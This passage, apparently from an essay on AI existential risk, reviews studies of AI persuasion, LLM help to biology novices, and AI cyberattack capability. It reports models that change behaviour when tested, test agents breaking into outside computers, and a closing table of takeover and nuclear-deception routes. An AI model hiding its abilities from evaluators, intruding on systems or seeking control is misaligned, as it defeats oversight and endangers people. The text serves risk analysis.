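Machines now have much of the language ability that this test assumes they lack. The best evidence that this ability adds to the danger comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a language model that tried to persuade them,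 and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the language models did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

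The models' advantage seems to have come from speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limit and 12 with it. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did.

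At human speed, the models were about as persuasive as well-prepared experts, and writing faster was enough to make them more persuasive than anyone in the study. A machine can also hold thousands of conversations at once, so it may gain far more influence than any person without using language better than the best people do.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

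Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later, the AI's effect among those who answered about policy had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A short-lived effect might be enough for an agent that needs someone to open a door once, but not for one that needs loyal helpers for years. The participants were also volunteers who risked at most a pound. The study shows that language models can out-argue experts in text, not that they could talk an officer into breaking the rules on nuclear weapons.

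### Novices in a biology laboratory

The evidence that language models widen access to dangerous biology is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off. In four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on the work of making a virus, without human guidance.

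The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what people feared.

The models may have helped despite this null result. The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, included no benefit and even some harm.

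Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This suggests that they often lacked practical skills, which are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, so it didn't test whether novices could set one up.

Language models seem to help more with work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues' biosecurity review reports a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. The review also mentions an analysis that criticizes trials like Hong's for understating the risk, because practical know-how may be less of a barrier than people think. Models have also improved since mid-2025. Hong's trial is therefore good evidence that fluent advice did not quickly turn novices into capable biologists in 2025, but weaker evidence about later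 models or people with more training.

### Attacks on computers

Official assessments are more definite about computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, covers cyberattacks, manipulation, biological weapons and loss of control. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) summarises its findings. AI systems can write harmful code and find weaknesses in software, and in 2025 an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Criminals can also buy ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

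Finding weaknesses in software does not require language. For decades, programmers have found them with simple tools that feed a program random inputs until it crashes. But language makes an attacker's work easier, because a person with little training can tell a language model in plain words what to do, and the model can read manuals, emails and error messages about the system under attack.

A cyberattack alone is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. It matters more as a step towards catastrophe by another route, because an agent that can break into computers may be able to get money, computing power or control of machinery. The report found that some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so tests may underestimate their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

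### Where each route needs language

In the table below, "users" means people need language to carry out the plan but the machine does not. "Neither" means the harm could happen without language once the system is running, although people needed language to build it.

| Route | Who needs language | Main doubt about an existential outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of biological design models | Users | Some people would probably survive and rebuild |
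| False alarm in an automated nuclear system | Neither | Nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could recover |
| Deception of people who control nuclear weapons | The machine | Same as for a false alarm |
| Permanent tyranny through surveillance and weapons | Users | The regime would still depend on people, who might overthrow it |
| Dependence on automated infrastructure | Neither | People could relearn the skills and replace the systems |
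| Gradual transfer of government to machines | The machine | People might keep the power to reverse it |
| Takeover by an agent with its own ends | Almost certainly the machine | The agent would have to keep control permanently |
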